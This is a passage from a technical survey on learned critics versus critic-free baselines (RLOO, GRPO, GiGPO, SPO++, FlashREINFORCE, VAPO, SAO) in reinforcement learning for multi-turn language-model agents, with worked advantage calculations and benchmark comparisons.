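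The most plausible explanation is that several small effects build on each other. Less noisy advantages give steadier updates, which is consistent with TPPO's smaller gradients. Its actor also kept making varied choices for longer, which gives the critic more informative rollouts. The new parameterization is not enough on its own, because TPPO's critic did far worse than the other versions when trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy.

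### Why critics learn the direction badly

The critic's training target is the same at every position in a rollout. In a failed solution of 8,000 tokens, the target is 0 at every token, including those before the mistake. A single rollout therefore doesn't show where the value should fall, and the critic has to learn this from other rollouts that share the good beginning but end differently.

With one reward per rollout, a critic has few outcomes to learn from. A batch of 512 solutions can supply millions of token positions but only 512 independent results. Distinguishing a value of 0.50 from 0.55 at two standard errors takes about 800 continuations from each state, and training usually provides only one. The critic therefore has to generalize from similar text, and fitting the average difficulty of each problem is much easier than locating its decisive steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues found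 that most reasoning steps hardly change the chance of success, so there are few decisive steps to learn from.

The critic's output layer is also usually newly initialized, so the first advantages are computed from value estimates that have not yet been fitted to any rewards.

Finally, the true values change as the actor changes. A state that was hopeless at training step 100 may be easy at step 400. This may explain why PPO's sign accuracy fell during training, but it cannot explain why accuracy was so low to begin with, because the standard critics in the fixed-actor test also stayed near 50%. The shared target and the small number of outcomes are more likely explanations for the low initial accuracy. Methods such as VC-PPO, VAPO and SAO change how the critic trains to address some of these problems.

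### Measurements in agent tasks

*VinePPO* and *TPPO* compared the values that critics predicted for each token with outcomes in single-turn mathematics. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on multi-turn coding problems, where TPPO beat PPO by 7.0 points on average, but did not test the critic's predictions there.

*ProAct* (2026) argues that traditional RL could train accurate critics because small networks generate huge numbers of samples. Language agents produce far fewer, which makes the critic's estimates noisy and training unstable. The method therefore uses Monte Carlo values, as VinePPO does.

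In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO on Sokoban, FrozenLake and WebShop and tracked the critic's explained variance against the sampled returns. On Sokoban, explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps, and they conclude that a constant would have predicted better in that phase. The gradients were large and the success rate was low and unstable. Training on Sokoban and FrozenLake became faster and steadier when they either replaced the critic's values with the average return at the start or trained the critic alone for 200 steps before the actor's first update.

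These remedies suggest that the bad critic caused the poor start. Pan and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to a fully trained critic on FrozenLake. The more noise they added, the worse the actor performed. This noise does not depend on the action, so with λ = 1 its only effect is to add variance. Variance alone can evidently ruin training, although training collapsed completely only when the noise was about 20 times the size of a typical value.

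Despite its poor start, the critic was useful on the agent tasks. PPO's best success rates were 31% on Sokoban, 61% on FrozenLake and 25% on WebShop, compared with 16%, 23% and 14% for GRPO. On mathematics, the two were nearly equal, at 37% and 38%. EVPO, which uses the critic only when its explained variance is positive, beat both on all four tasks, reaching 60% on Sokoban. Each figure is the highest success rate reached during a training run, measured on only 32 test tasks, so the exact values are uncertain.

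Pan and colleagues' critic still gives a value for every token. Ren and colleagues' search agent is a closer test of turn-level values, because its turn-level advantages use the critic only at turn boundaries. Its rollouts average about eight turns, so with a turn-level λ of 0.6, the final reward has a weight of only 3% in the first turn's advantage, and nearly all of that turn's credit comes from the critic's later values. With λ = 0.8, the reward's weight is 21%. The agent's success rate on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, was 47.5% with λ = 0.6 and 48.1% with λ = 0.8. If the critic's values were useless, the agent should have learned much less with λ = 0.6.

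This suggests that the critic's values at turn boundaries carry useful information, but the evidence is indirect and each setting had only one training run. Ren and colleagues also found that explained variance late in training was higher for their method than for PPO. They warn that this does not prove their critic is more accurate, because each method's score depends on its own rollouts.

No published test seems to compare a turn-level critic with Monte Carlo values in an agent task. The papers on ArCHer, Turn-PPO and VETTA report how well the actors performed. The closest direct evidence comes from a single task, the flight search in which Biré and colleagues' turn-level critic usually ranked a wrong action first.

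The results from mathematics do not settle how accurate a turn-level critic would be. The intervals in *TPPO* cover a tenth of a solution, which can be hundreds of tokens, about as long as a turn. The near-chance accuracy is therefore not just a failure to judge single tokens, and a coarser unit would not necessarily improve it. However, a math solution contains only the model's own words, while an agent also receives observations from its environment. The next observation may show an error message or the wrong product, which should make a change in value easier to recognize.

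A direct test would be practical in a simulated game such as Sokoban, where replaying the same moves restores any position exactly. With 64 puzzles, eight rollouts of each, five turns per rollout and 128 continuations per turn, the test would take about 330,000 continuations. *TPPO* used about 590,000 for each critic at each test. Such a test would be much harder with live websites or human users, because researchers cannot return them to an earlier state.

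## Why methods without a critic became common

Many people training language models stopped using a critic in 2024 and 2025, partly because they doubted its learned value estimates. A critic also takes a lot of memory and needs careful tuning. Most of the arguments against critics came from tasks with one response and one reward, where an average over a few samples can replace the critic with little drawback. These arguments are weaker for agents that work over many turns, and newer critic-free methods are designed for this setting.

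### RLOO: a baseline from the other samples

In early 2024, PPO was the standard RL method for tuning chat models on human preferences. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) criticized it for requiring specialist experience to tune and for usually keeping four models in memory: the actor, a frozen copy of the initial actor, the reward model that scores the answers, and the critic.

Their main argument concerns the token view. The reward model scores only complete answers, so they treat the whole answer as one action. The prompt is then the only state, and the trainer needs only one value, the expected reward for that prompt. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) estimates it from other answers to the same prompt. For k answers with rewards R₁ to R_k, the advantage of answer i is

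$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j$$

The average leaves out the answer's own reward, so the baseline does not depend on the action and the gradient stays unbiased.

A critic can also reduce noise through bootstrapping, but Ahmadian and colleagues argue that chat models do not need this because a pretrained actor puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, which keeps the gradients fairly steady. When they ran PPO with λ at 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, the reward fell with each reduction in λ.

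They also used GPT-4 to judge how often each method's answers beat reference answers:

| Method | Baseline | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Learned | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient, λ = 1, no clipping | Learned | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | Running average of rewards | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | The other three answers | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

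On dialogue with Llama, RLOO beat PPO by 32.1 points, but little of that gap came from PPO's learned baseline. Setting λ to 1 and removing the clipping gained 20.3 points while keeping a learned baseline. Replacing that baseline with a running average and treating the answer as one action gained another 3.0, and sampling four answers per prompt gained the remaining 8.8. The experiment is therefore better evidence against bootstrapping from a critic than against using one as a baseline. PPO's answers also averaged only about 17 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO, so the PPO run may have gone badly.

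### GRPO and DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and gave two reasons for removing the critic. A critic is typically about as large as the actor, and a reward that arrives only at the last token makes it hard to train accurate values for all the others. GRPO samples G answers to the same question and gives every token of answer i the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

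The rest of the objective is PPO's clipped ratio plus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. According to Lambert, removing the critic reduces the number of copies of the language model from three to two. The method needs more sampling, however, because the quality of the baseline depends on the group of sampled answers. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question in this first version.

DeepSeek had already used GRPO for DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3 (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024) before it trained the reasoning models described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to reason through RL alone, generating 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps. This showed that training without a critic could work at large scale, but not that a critic would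 have failed.

In a supplement to that paper, DeepSeek adds a reason specific to long reasoning. The final reward is hard to predict from an unfinished response, because the model may later notice and correct an earlier mistake. The supplement also compares PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source implementations, but came close to it at λ = 1. DeepSeek concludes that a well-tuned PPO can compete with GRPO, but that the tuning and the second model require extra compute.

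DeepSeek also argues that PPO may discourage long answers because it subtracts a penalty from the reward for every token's deviation from the reference model. GRPO puts this penalty in the loss instead. This difference doesn't depend on the critic, since a PPO trainer can also put the penalty in the loss.

### One group in numbers

Suppose four rollouts of the shirt request earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is

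$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3\times 0.25^2}{4}} = 0.433$$

so the successful rollout gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

| | The success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | +1.00 | −0.33 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| GRPO, standard deviation with divisor 3 | +1.50 | −0.50 |

The last row shows how GRPO's estimate depends on the convention used for the standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026) lists this as a factor, along with group size and the diversity of rewards. The three versions differ only in scale within a group, but across groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to lopsided results. A single success in eight rollouts gets +2.65, while each success in an evenly split group gets +1.

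If all four rollouts in a group fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. As *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the only gradient left comes from the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Such groups are common when tasks are very easy or very hard. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight contain no success.

One remedy, also used in that paper, is to collect rollouts with nonzero advantages in a buffer and update the actor once the buffer is full. This avoids wasted updates, but generating the discarded rollouts still takes compute.

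### What changes over many turns

When a task takes a single response, one advantage per rollout is also a turn-level advantage. In a longer task, GRPO still gives every turn the same advantage, and this adds the most noise once the outcome is settled. Suppose the agent makes a mistake that leaves a 1% chance of success on a task where the average is 50%. An exact critic with λ = 1 would give the remaining turns an advantage of −0.01 in nearly every case. RLOO, or GRPO without division by the standard deviation, would give each of them about −0.5. An ALFWorld episode can last 50 turns, so most of a rollout may come after such a mistake.

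GRPO can give turns different advantages if each turn is scored. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant in which a second reward model rates each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized ratings from its step onward. This variant again requires an additional model, though, and step ratings may be hard to obtain for agent tasks.

A group also needs several rollouts from the same starting point. A simulator can be reset to provide them, but a real customer makes a request only once, and a live shop's stock and prices change between attempts. Even in a simulator, a batch of a given size covers fewer tasks when several rollouts share each one.

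Rollout times vary far more for agents than for single answers, and a group isn't complete until its slowest rollout finishes. If one rollout in 20 takes ten times as long as the rest, about a third of groups of eight and more than half of groups of 16 contain a slow one.

Finally, the environment adds randomness at every turn. If each reply from the shop has a 5% chance of ruining the task whatever the agent does, a flawless agent fails 5% of one-turn tasks and 64% of 20-turn tasks. Group comparison then makes every turn of those failed rollouts less probable. Ahmadian and colleagues anticipated this limit on their argument, writing that it is worthwhile to accept some bias to reduce variance in a highly stochastic environment. They found this unnecessary only because their own setting was stable.

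The memory argument applies to agents too, but VETTA's two-block critic suggests that a critic can sometimes be much smaller than the actor. The worry about self-correction also applies, since an agent can return from a wrong page.

### GiGPO: comparing actions from the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which keeps the group of rollouts of the same task but makes finer comparisons within it. These rollouts often pass through the same page or room, sometimes repeatedly, because agents wander and go back. GiGPO finds these repeated states after the rollouts have finished and compares what the agent did next each time.

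For each turn, GiGPO computes the discounted return from that turn onward. It collects all visits to the same state in a group of rollouts, subtracts their average return from each one's return, and optionally divides by their standard deviation. The result is the step advantage. The turn's final advantage is the usual advantage from comparing whole rollouts plus ω times the step advantage, with ω = 1 in all the experiments.

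An adapted version of their own example shows how this works. In one rollout, the shopping agent reaches the results page, opens the polyester shirt, goes back, opens a cotton shirt and buys it. In another, it moves on to the next page of results and fails. With γ = 0.95 per turn and no division by the standard deviation, the three visits to the results page give:

| Action from the results page | Discounted return | Step advantage | With the rollout's advantage |
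|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cotton shirt | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.85 |
| Open the polyester shirt | 0.86 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.60 | −1.10 |

The order is right, but the polyester shirt still gets a positive advantage because the agent recovered from that mistake. Its advantage differs from the cotton shirt's only because of the discount, so the two would be equal with γ = 1.

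The average return over visits to a state is a Monte Carlo estimate of that state's value. GiGPO therefore uses turn-level values without training a network to predict them, but only for states that recur in the current batch.

Feng and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with three random seeds per method and groups of eight rollouts:

| Success rate | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
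|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a critic | 54.4% | 51.5% | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| RLOO | 69.7% | 52.1% | 75.5% | 65.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, with division | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| GiGPO, without division | 86.1% | 67.4% | 90.2% | 75.2% |

GiGPO had the best result in every column, and its gains over GRPO are large compared with the variation between seeds. In an ablation on the 1.5B model, removing either the rollout comparison or the step comparison lowered success substantially. The extra calculations took about half a second per iteration, while the rest took 363 seconds. This overhead is negligible, though it is about 0.15%, not the "< 0.002%" that the paper states.

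The comparison between PPO and GRPO is less clear. GRPO scored far higher on ALFWorld with the smaller model. PPO scored two to three points higher on both benchmarks with the larger one, but that gap is within the variation between seeds. All the RL methods used the same settings, which may have hurt PPO because its critic needs separate tuning. The version of PPO also matters, since the stronger versions that Chen and colleagues tested at 7B nearly matched GiGPO on WebShop and beat it on ALFWorld. Li and colleagues saw GRPO crash repeatedly, but they did not test GiGPO.

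### When states rarely repeat

If a state occurs only once, its return equals its group's average, so its step advantage is 0. If no state repeats, GiGPO becomes GRPO. In the ALFWorld runs with the 1.5B model, fewer than 35% of the distinct states were visited only once. The method suits ALFWorld because the text follows a fixed format and an undertrained agent often loops. Early in training, more than a fifth of the state groups had ten or more members. By iteration 140, most had six to eight, because the eight rollouts followed nearly the same path. This left many matching states but fewer different actions to compare.

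*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) states that GiGPO needs a function that decides whether two states are equivalent. An exact text match is easy to compute but misses equivalent states if a page contains a clock or a changing advertisement. It can also treat different states as equivalent. A shopping site shows the same results page before and after the agent has read that a shirt is polyester, but the agent is more likely to succeed the second time. Feng and colleagues suggested matching similar states through embeddings, which represent texts as vectors, but left this to future work.

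Three methods from 2026 use the same matches to build a graph, with states as nodes and actions as links. Suppose one rollout reaches the cotton shirt's page with a short query and then orders the wrong size, while another reaches the same page with a longer query and succeeds. GiGPO gives the short query a return of 0 and the long one a positive return. A method that uses a graph can give both queries the same credit because they lead to the same page.

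GraphGPO, introduced in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026), merges all rollouts into one graph and compares actions that leave the same state, on the assumption that good actions shorten the distance to the goal. G2PO, from *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives each group of identical observations an average value and derives advantages from both nodes and links.

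*Back to the Definition* (2026) replaces GraphGPO's assumption about distance with the standard definition of value. It repeatedly applies

$$V(u) = \sum_a \hat\pi(a\mid u)\sum_v \hat P(v\mid u,a)\,\gamma V(v)$$

where u and v are states, and π̂ and P̂ are the frequencies of actions and of the environment's replies in the sampled rollouts. This is bootstrapping with a table in place of a neural network. The paper proves that the advantages approach the true ones as the graph becomes saturated. The guarantee is of little use on an open website, where new rollouts keep adding states that no earlier rollout visited.

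### SPO++: a stored success rate for each task

Other critic-free methods run each task once per update rather than several times as a group. Single-stream policy optimization (SPO) replaces the group average with a running record of how often the agent has succeeded at each task. *SPO++* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) refines SPO for asynchronous training, in which the trainer updates the actor as rollouts arrive instead of waiting for all of them.

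The record holds a weight α for past successes and β for past failures, and the baseline is α/(α + β). With α = 3 and β = 7, a success gets an advantage of +0.7 and a failure −0.3, before rescaling. Old results lose 12.5% of their weight with each new version of the actor, so if the next rollout succeeds, the baseline rises from 0.30 to about 0.37. A result's weight depends on which version of the actor produced it, not on the order in which rollouts finish.

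SPO++ also corrects a mismatch in how SPO treats long rollouts. SPO centres the advantages so that they sum to zero over rollouts, but its loss averages over tokens, so a long failure counts for more than a short success. For example, if a success of 1,000 tokens has an advantage of +0.5 and a failure of 3,000 tokens has an advantage of −0.5, the average over tokens is −0.25 and the update pushes probabilities down overall. SPO++ subtracts this token-weighted mean instead, which makes the advantages +0.75 and −0.25, so they sum to zero over the 4,000 tokens.

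On ALFWorld with a 2-billion-parameter model, the average reward over the whole training run was 0.68 with SPO++ and 0.52 with SPO. By the end of training, the difference was only about five points and varied widely between runs, so the main benefit of SPO++ was faster learning. In a separate test, the token-weighted normalization contributed most of the early improvement. Ruan and colleagues did not compare SPO++ with GRPO or with a critic. The method also needs recurring tasks and initial success estimates from earlier data, so it does not solve the problem of a customer who asks only once.

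### FlashREINFORCE: one rollout and a batch average

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, removed even the record for each task. Their baseline is the average reward of all the rollouts in the current batch, much like the one in GEM, and every rollout can come from a different task. For B rollouts, where rollout i has reward R_i and T_i tokens, the actor maximizes

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{m_i\,(R_i-\bar R)}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\rho_{i,t}$$

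Here R̄ is the batch average, and ρ is the usual probability ratio for each token, without clipping. Dividing by T_i gives long and short rollouts the same weight, which is another way to fix the imbalance in the previous example. The advantages stay at +0.5 and −0.5, but each applies to one rollout's average.

The factor m_i is 1 if the rollout is kept and 0 if it is discarded. In asynchronous training, the actor may have changed several times since a rollout began. FlashREINFORCE measures how far the probability of each sampled token has moved, averages this over the rollout, and discards the whole rollout if the average exceeds a threshold. Hu and colleagues also tried discarding individual tokens by the same measure, but training collapsed after about 1,200 updates. They attribute this to discarded tokens still influencing the text after them.

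The FlashREINFORCE experiments were larger than those in most work on turn-level critics. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably for 6,000 updates on rollouts from a policy about four versions old, and its average on two AIME competitions rose from 21.7% to 33.7%. A 30-billion-parameter model trained for 1,450 updates on rollouts about eight versions old. In that setting, FlashREINFORCE averaged 67.1% on mathematics with a Python tool after 800 updates, compared with 60.3% for GRPO. A 7B model trained with GRPO stopped calling the tool within about 200 steps.

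These gains do not come from using one rollout per task. In a controlled test with the 1.5B model, Hu and colleagues gave a group method the same loss and filter. The version with 128 problems and one rollout each stayed within half a point of the version with 32 problems and four rollouts each. The group is therefore unnecessary in this setting, which suggests that GRPO's problems come from its loss or its handling of old rollouts.

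However, the controlled test suited a batch-average baseline. Its training problems all had initial success rates between 20% and 80%, so one number near the middle was a reasonable baseline for each of them. If a task succeeds 5% of the time in a batch that averages 50%, using the batch average as the baseline would make the mean squared advantage about five times as large as using the task's exact value of 5%.

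On ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the critic-free method FlashREINFORCE reached 98.3% on familiar kinds of rooms and 96.5% on new ones after 12,800 rollouts. Chen and colleagues reported 95.5% for VETTA with an actor of the same size. These results don't show that the critic-free method is better, because the two papers used different training setups and the gap is within the sampling error of a test with 140 tasks. But ALFWorld is a weak test of turn-level critics, since an agent can nearly master it when every turn gets the same credit.

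Hu and colleagues compared FlashREINFORCE with three other critic-free methods: GRPO, their own group variant and a method that uses single rollouts. Their tool-use tasks were short, with the 30B model calling Python about twice per rollout, so there was little credit to divide between turns. They do not claim the best possible accuracy, and they acknowledge that a learned value model, such as SAO's, can refine credit across the turns of a longer task.

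## What it takes to train a usable critic for long agent tasks

SAO trains agents with a learned critic and one rollout per task. It builds on VC-PPO and VAPO, two sets of fixes for PPO that ByteDance researchers developed in 2025 for math problems answered in a single long response. Ordinary PPO damaged the model soon after training began on those problems.

### Why PPO collapsed on long reasoning

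In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition problems that require thousands of tokens of reasoning. With standard PPO settings, the responses soon became much shorter and accuracy fell. They attribute both problems to how the critic is initialized and how it learns.

Trainers commonly start the critic as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score only complete responses. The critic therefore gives low scores to unfinished text, and its values rise as a response gets longer. This looks like improvement even if the actor's chance of success stays the same. Yuan and colleagues found that earlier tokens had more inflated advantages, and they argue that this pushed the actor towards short responses.

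Yuan and colleagues' remedy is value pretraining. Before RL starts, they freeze the actor, sample many responses from it, and train the critic on the returns. The critic's loss first fell quickly, which they interpret as learning the range of the rewards, and then slowly, as the critic learned which tokens help. After 100 steps of RL, accuracy on the AIME competition was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect the longest pretraining caused overfitting, but the five-point drop could also be chance because the test is so small.

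The critic has trouble learning because PPO implementations usually compute its targets with the same λ as the actor's advantages, often 0.95. At that value, the final reward barely affects the targets for tokens 100 positions earlier, so in a response of several thousand tokens, nearly every target consists of the critic's own estimates. Decoupled GAE sets λ to 1 for the critic, so that it learns from sampled returns, and keeps λ below 1 for the actor, whose updates are more sensitive to noise.

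VC-PPO combines value pretraining with decoupled GAE. With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, the AIME results were:

| Method | Actor's λ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | – | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 29.4% |

With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%.

The drop at λ = 1 suggests that the critic's later values had some use, because a lower λ makes the actor depend on them more. Ahmadian and colleagues and DeepSeek found instead that PPO improved as λ rose to 1. Pretraining the critic may explain the difference, but neither set of experiments tested this.

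Yuan and colleagues also claim that training the critic with a different λ from the actor's adds no bias to the policy gradient. Their derivation shows this only for the value used as the baseline. Errors in the critic's later values still bias the update when the actor's λ is below 1.

### VAPO: a λ that depends on length

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both remedies and changed the actor's λ. A fixed λ of 0.95 makes a token's advantage depend mainly on the next 20 tokens, whether the response has 100 tokens or 10,000. VAPO instead calculates λ from the length l of the response:

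$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

The number of following tokens that matter is roughly 1/(1 − λ), which equals αl. The parameter α therefore sets this window as a share of the response. With VAPO's α of 0.05:

| Response length | λ | Window |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.80 | 5 tokens |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.98 | 50 tokens |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.998 | 500 tokens |

Longer responses get a longer window, but the actor still relies heavily on the critic. For a token halfway through a long response, the final reward has a weight of only about 0.00005 in the advantage.

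Yue and colleagues also adopted several changes from critic-free training, then removed VAPO's parts one at a time. Their comparison includes DAPO, a refined version of GRPO.

| Method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| VAPO | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| With one λ for actor and critic | 33 |
| Without the length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Without a looser upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Without equal weight for every token in the loss | 53 |
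| Without extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Without repeated sampling of each problem | 55 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| PPO | 5 |

Value pretraining made the largest difference by far. Without it, training collapsed much as it did with ordinary PPO. The version with a single λ also tests a pretrained critic with targets computed at 0.95, which the VC-PPO experiments apparently never did. Yuan and colleagues' ablation of decoupling scored nearly the same as their run with an actor λ of 1, so it appears to have set both parameters to 1.

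VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO does not isolate the effect of the critic, because VAPO also trains the model to imitate correct responses directly and scored only 54 without that training. The lead is probably not due to one lucky run, since three repetitions all peaked at 60 or 61.

Neither paper compared the critic's predictions with Monte Carlo values. Training succeeded with such low λ settings, which suggests that the critics detected useful changes within a response. This is hard to reconcile with the near-chance sign accuracy that *TPPO* found in standard critics.

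### How SAO trains with one rollout per task

*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (SAO; Hou, Li and colleagues, July 2026) applied these ideas to agents that use tools over many turns. SAO trains on each rollout soon after it finishes, without waiting for the slowest rollout in a group. Because it uses only one rollout per task, it has no group average to use as a baseline, so it needs a critic.

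SAO has to handle rollouts that began under an older actor, since the actor may change several times before a long task ends. It divides each token's current probability by the probability recorded when the actor wrote it, and drops the token from the update if the ratio is outside a set range. The range was 0.7 to 6 for mathematics and 0.2 to 4 for coding. Both ranges are wider than PPO's usual 0.8 to 1.2, but SAO applies both limits whether a token's advantage is positive or negative. PPO doesn't cap high ratios when the advantage is negative, so a token with a ratio of 10, which SAO would drop, gets ten times the normal weight.

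Four other choices concern the critic:

- **More frequent updates.** The critic gets two updates for each update of the actor, so that its values keep up with the actor's behaviour.
- **Frozen attention layers.** Attention layers combine information from different positions in the text. In pilot runs, they produced most of the critic's very large gradients, so Hou and colleagues train only its other layers.
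- **Large-scale value pretraining.** Hou and colleagues call the critic's cold start a major bottleneck and say that far more pretraining data helped. They do not report how much data they used or how results changed with the amount.
- **Separate λ settings.** The critic uses λ = 1, and the actor uses VAPO's length-dependent formula with α = 1.5 instead of 0.05. About half of the final reward's weight then reaches the first token of a long rollout, so SAO's actor relies less on the critic than VAPO's does.

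### Skipping the observation

A token-level critic for agents must also deal with the environment's text between responses. SAO's GAE goes directly from the last token of one response to the first token of the next:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{first token of next response}) - V(\text{last token of this response})$$

Suppose that in the shopping episode, the critic's value is 0.25 at the last token of the response that opens the polyester shirt's product page and 0.20 at the start of the next response. With γ = 1, the residual is −0.05. The calculation uses no values from tokens inside the product page.

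The token-level part of VETTA uses the same link. The link matters most when λ is below 1, because ordinary GAE would shrink later TD errors at every token of the page. With λ = 0.9995, a 2,000-token page would reduce them to 37% of their size. With γ = λ = 1, the critic's values inside the page would cancel out even without the link.

Hou and colleagues' method removes only the critic's estimates at positions inside the page the shop returns. They describe this as filtering out the randomness of the environment's feedback, which overstates the effect. The next response begins after the agent has read the page, so the critic's estimate there still depends on what the page contained, and any drop in value from an unlucky search result still enters the residual. Hou and colleagues do not report a test of this part of the method alone.

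### How much of SAO's gain comes from the critic

The experiments used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. For mathematics, the agent could run Python code between stretches of reasoning. For coding, it had to fix problems in real software projects, and its score was the share of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified that it solved.

| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT 2025 | IMOAnswerBench | SWE-bench Verified |
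|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 | 23.0 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 | – |
| GRPO with SAO's clipping | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 27.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 | 29.8 |

The new clipping accounts for most of the gain over plain GRPO. It added 9.3 of the 13.1 points on AIME 2025 and between 65% and 80% of the gain on the other mathematics tests. GRPO trained stably with the clipping but collapsed after about 160 steps without it, so the plain GRPO scores come from a much shorter period of useful training.

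In this comparison, the critic can account for at most the remaining 3.8 points on AIME 2025, which is little more than one problem out of 30. SAO also differs from the improved GRPO in that each batch covers 128 tasks with one rollout each, rather than 16 tasks with eight rollouts each, and its data are fresher because no rollout waits for a group. On SWE-bench Verified, the lead of 2.8 points equals 14 tasks, and each score has a standard error of about two points from the choice of tasks alone.

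SAO's lead on all five tests makes chance a less likely explanation. The curves for SAO and the improved GRPO stayed close until about step 400, then separated. At about the same point, the explained variance of SAO's critic rose clearly above that of a critic updated once per batch. This timing is consistent with a better critic having helped, but does not prove that it did.

The ablations vary the critic more directly:

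| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per actor update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| All critic layers trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| VAPO, without SAO's clipping | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Average of recent rewards instead of a critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

Both critic settings seem to help, but which one matters more differs between the two tests. Training all layers lowered the score by 6.7 points on AIME and 0.3 on BeyondAIME, while using one update lowered it by 2.3 and 5.0. The effects may depend on the test, or the difference may be noise between runs.

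The critic's apparent gain of 17.5 points on AIME in the last row is relative to a run whose baseline was the average of the eight most recent rewards for the same problem. That run ended slightly below the model's accuracy before RL, so the model had evidently learned little. The average also lags behind an improving actor because it uses rewards from earlier visits to the problem. FlashREINFORCE trained stably with one rollout per task and a batch average, so this baseline's failure does not show that single rollouts require a critic.

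The VAPO result is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. VAPO collapsed after about 90 steps but has a score of 91.3 on AIME, while SAO reached only 89.8 after 400 steps in another experiment. Unless the settings differed, VAPO learned far faster than SAO before collapsing.

Hou and colleagues also simulated a change in users' preferences. The agent wrote short texts and was rewarded first for a cute style, then for an exaggerated adolescent style, and finally for a classical one. After each change, rewards recovered faster with SAO than with a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards. The critic can learn that a particular style no longer earns a reward, whereas the average is the same for every style.

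According to Hou and colleagues, SAO was part of the agentic RL used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token. This suggests that a learned critic is practical at this scale, but they report no results for a version of GLM-5.2 trained without one, so the critic's contribution is unknown.

### SAO's test of turn-level values

SAO's critic estimates a value for every token. Hou and colleagues also tried giving each turn one value and one advantage, which all its tokens shared. They compared the versions on mathematics with Python after 400 training steps:

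| Critic's values | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| One per token | 89.8 | 66.8 |
| One per turn, from the response's last token | 87.3 | 62.8 |
| One per turn, averaged over the response's tokens | 85.8 | 60.5 |

They attribute the result to the finer training signal from token-level values. The result counts against turn-level critics, and it comes from a larger model than the experiments with Turn-PPO or VETTA. But the two turn-level versions take the turn's value from the response itself, while Turn-PPO takes it from the end of the observation, before the response begins.

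This difference can remove the signal that the actor needs. For example, the chance of success is 0.25 after the response that opens the polyester shirt. With γ = λ = 1, the last-token version subtracts this 0.25 from the final reward. The response's advantage is then +0.75 in the quarter of rollouts where the agent recovers and −0.25 in the rest, which averages to zero. If the critic is exact, the average is zero for every response, because the subtracted value already includes the response's effect. Subtracting the value from before the response, 0.70, would have given an average advantage of −0.45.

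VAGEN also starts with values from the end of each response, but its second pass adds the change in value within the response. SAO's turn-level versions have no such pass. The last-token version still improved on the initial model, so its critic must have been inexact, unless the code differed from the published formula.

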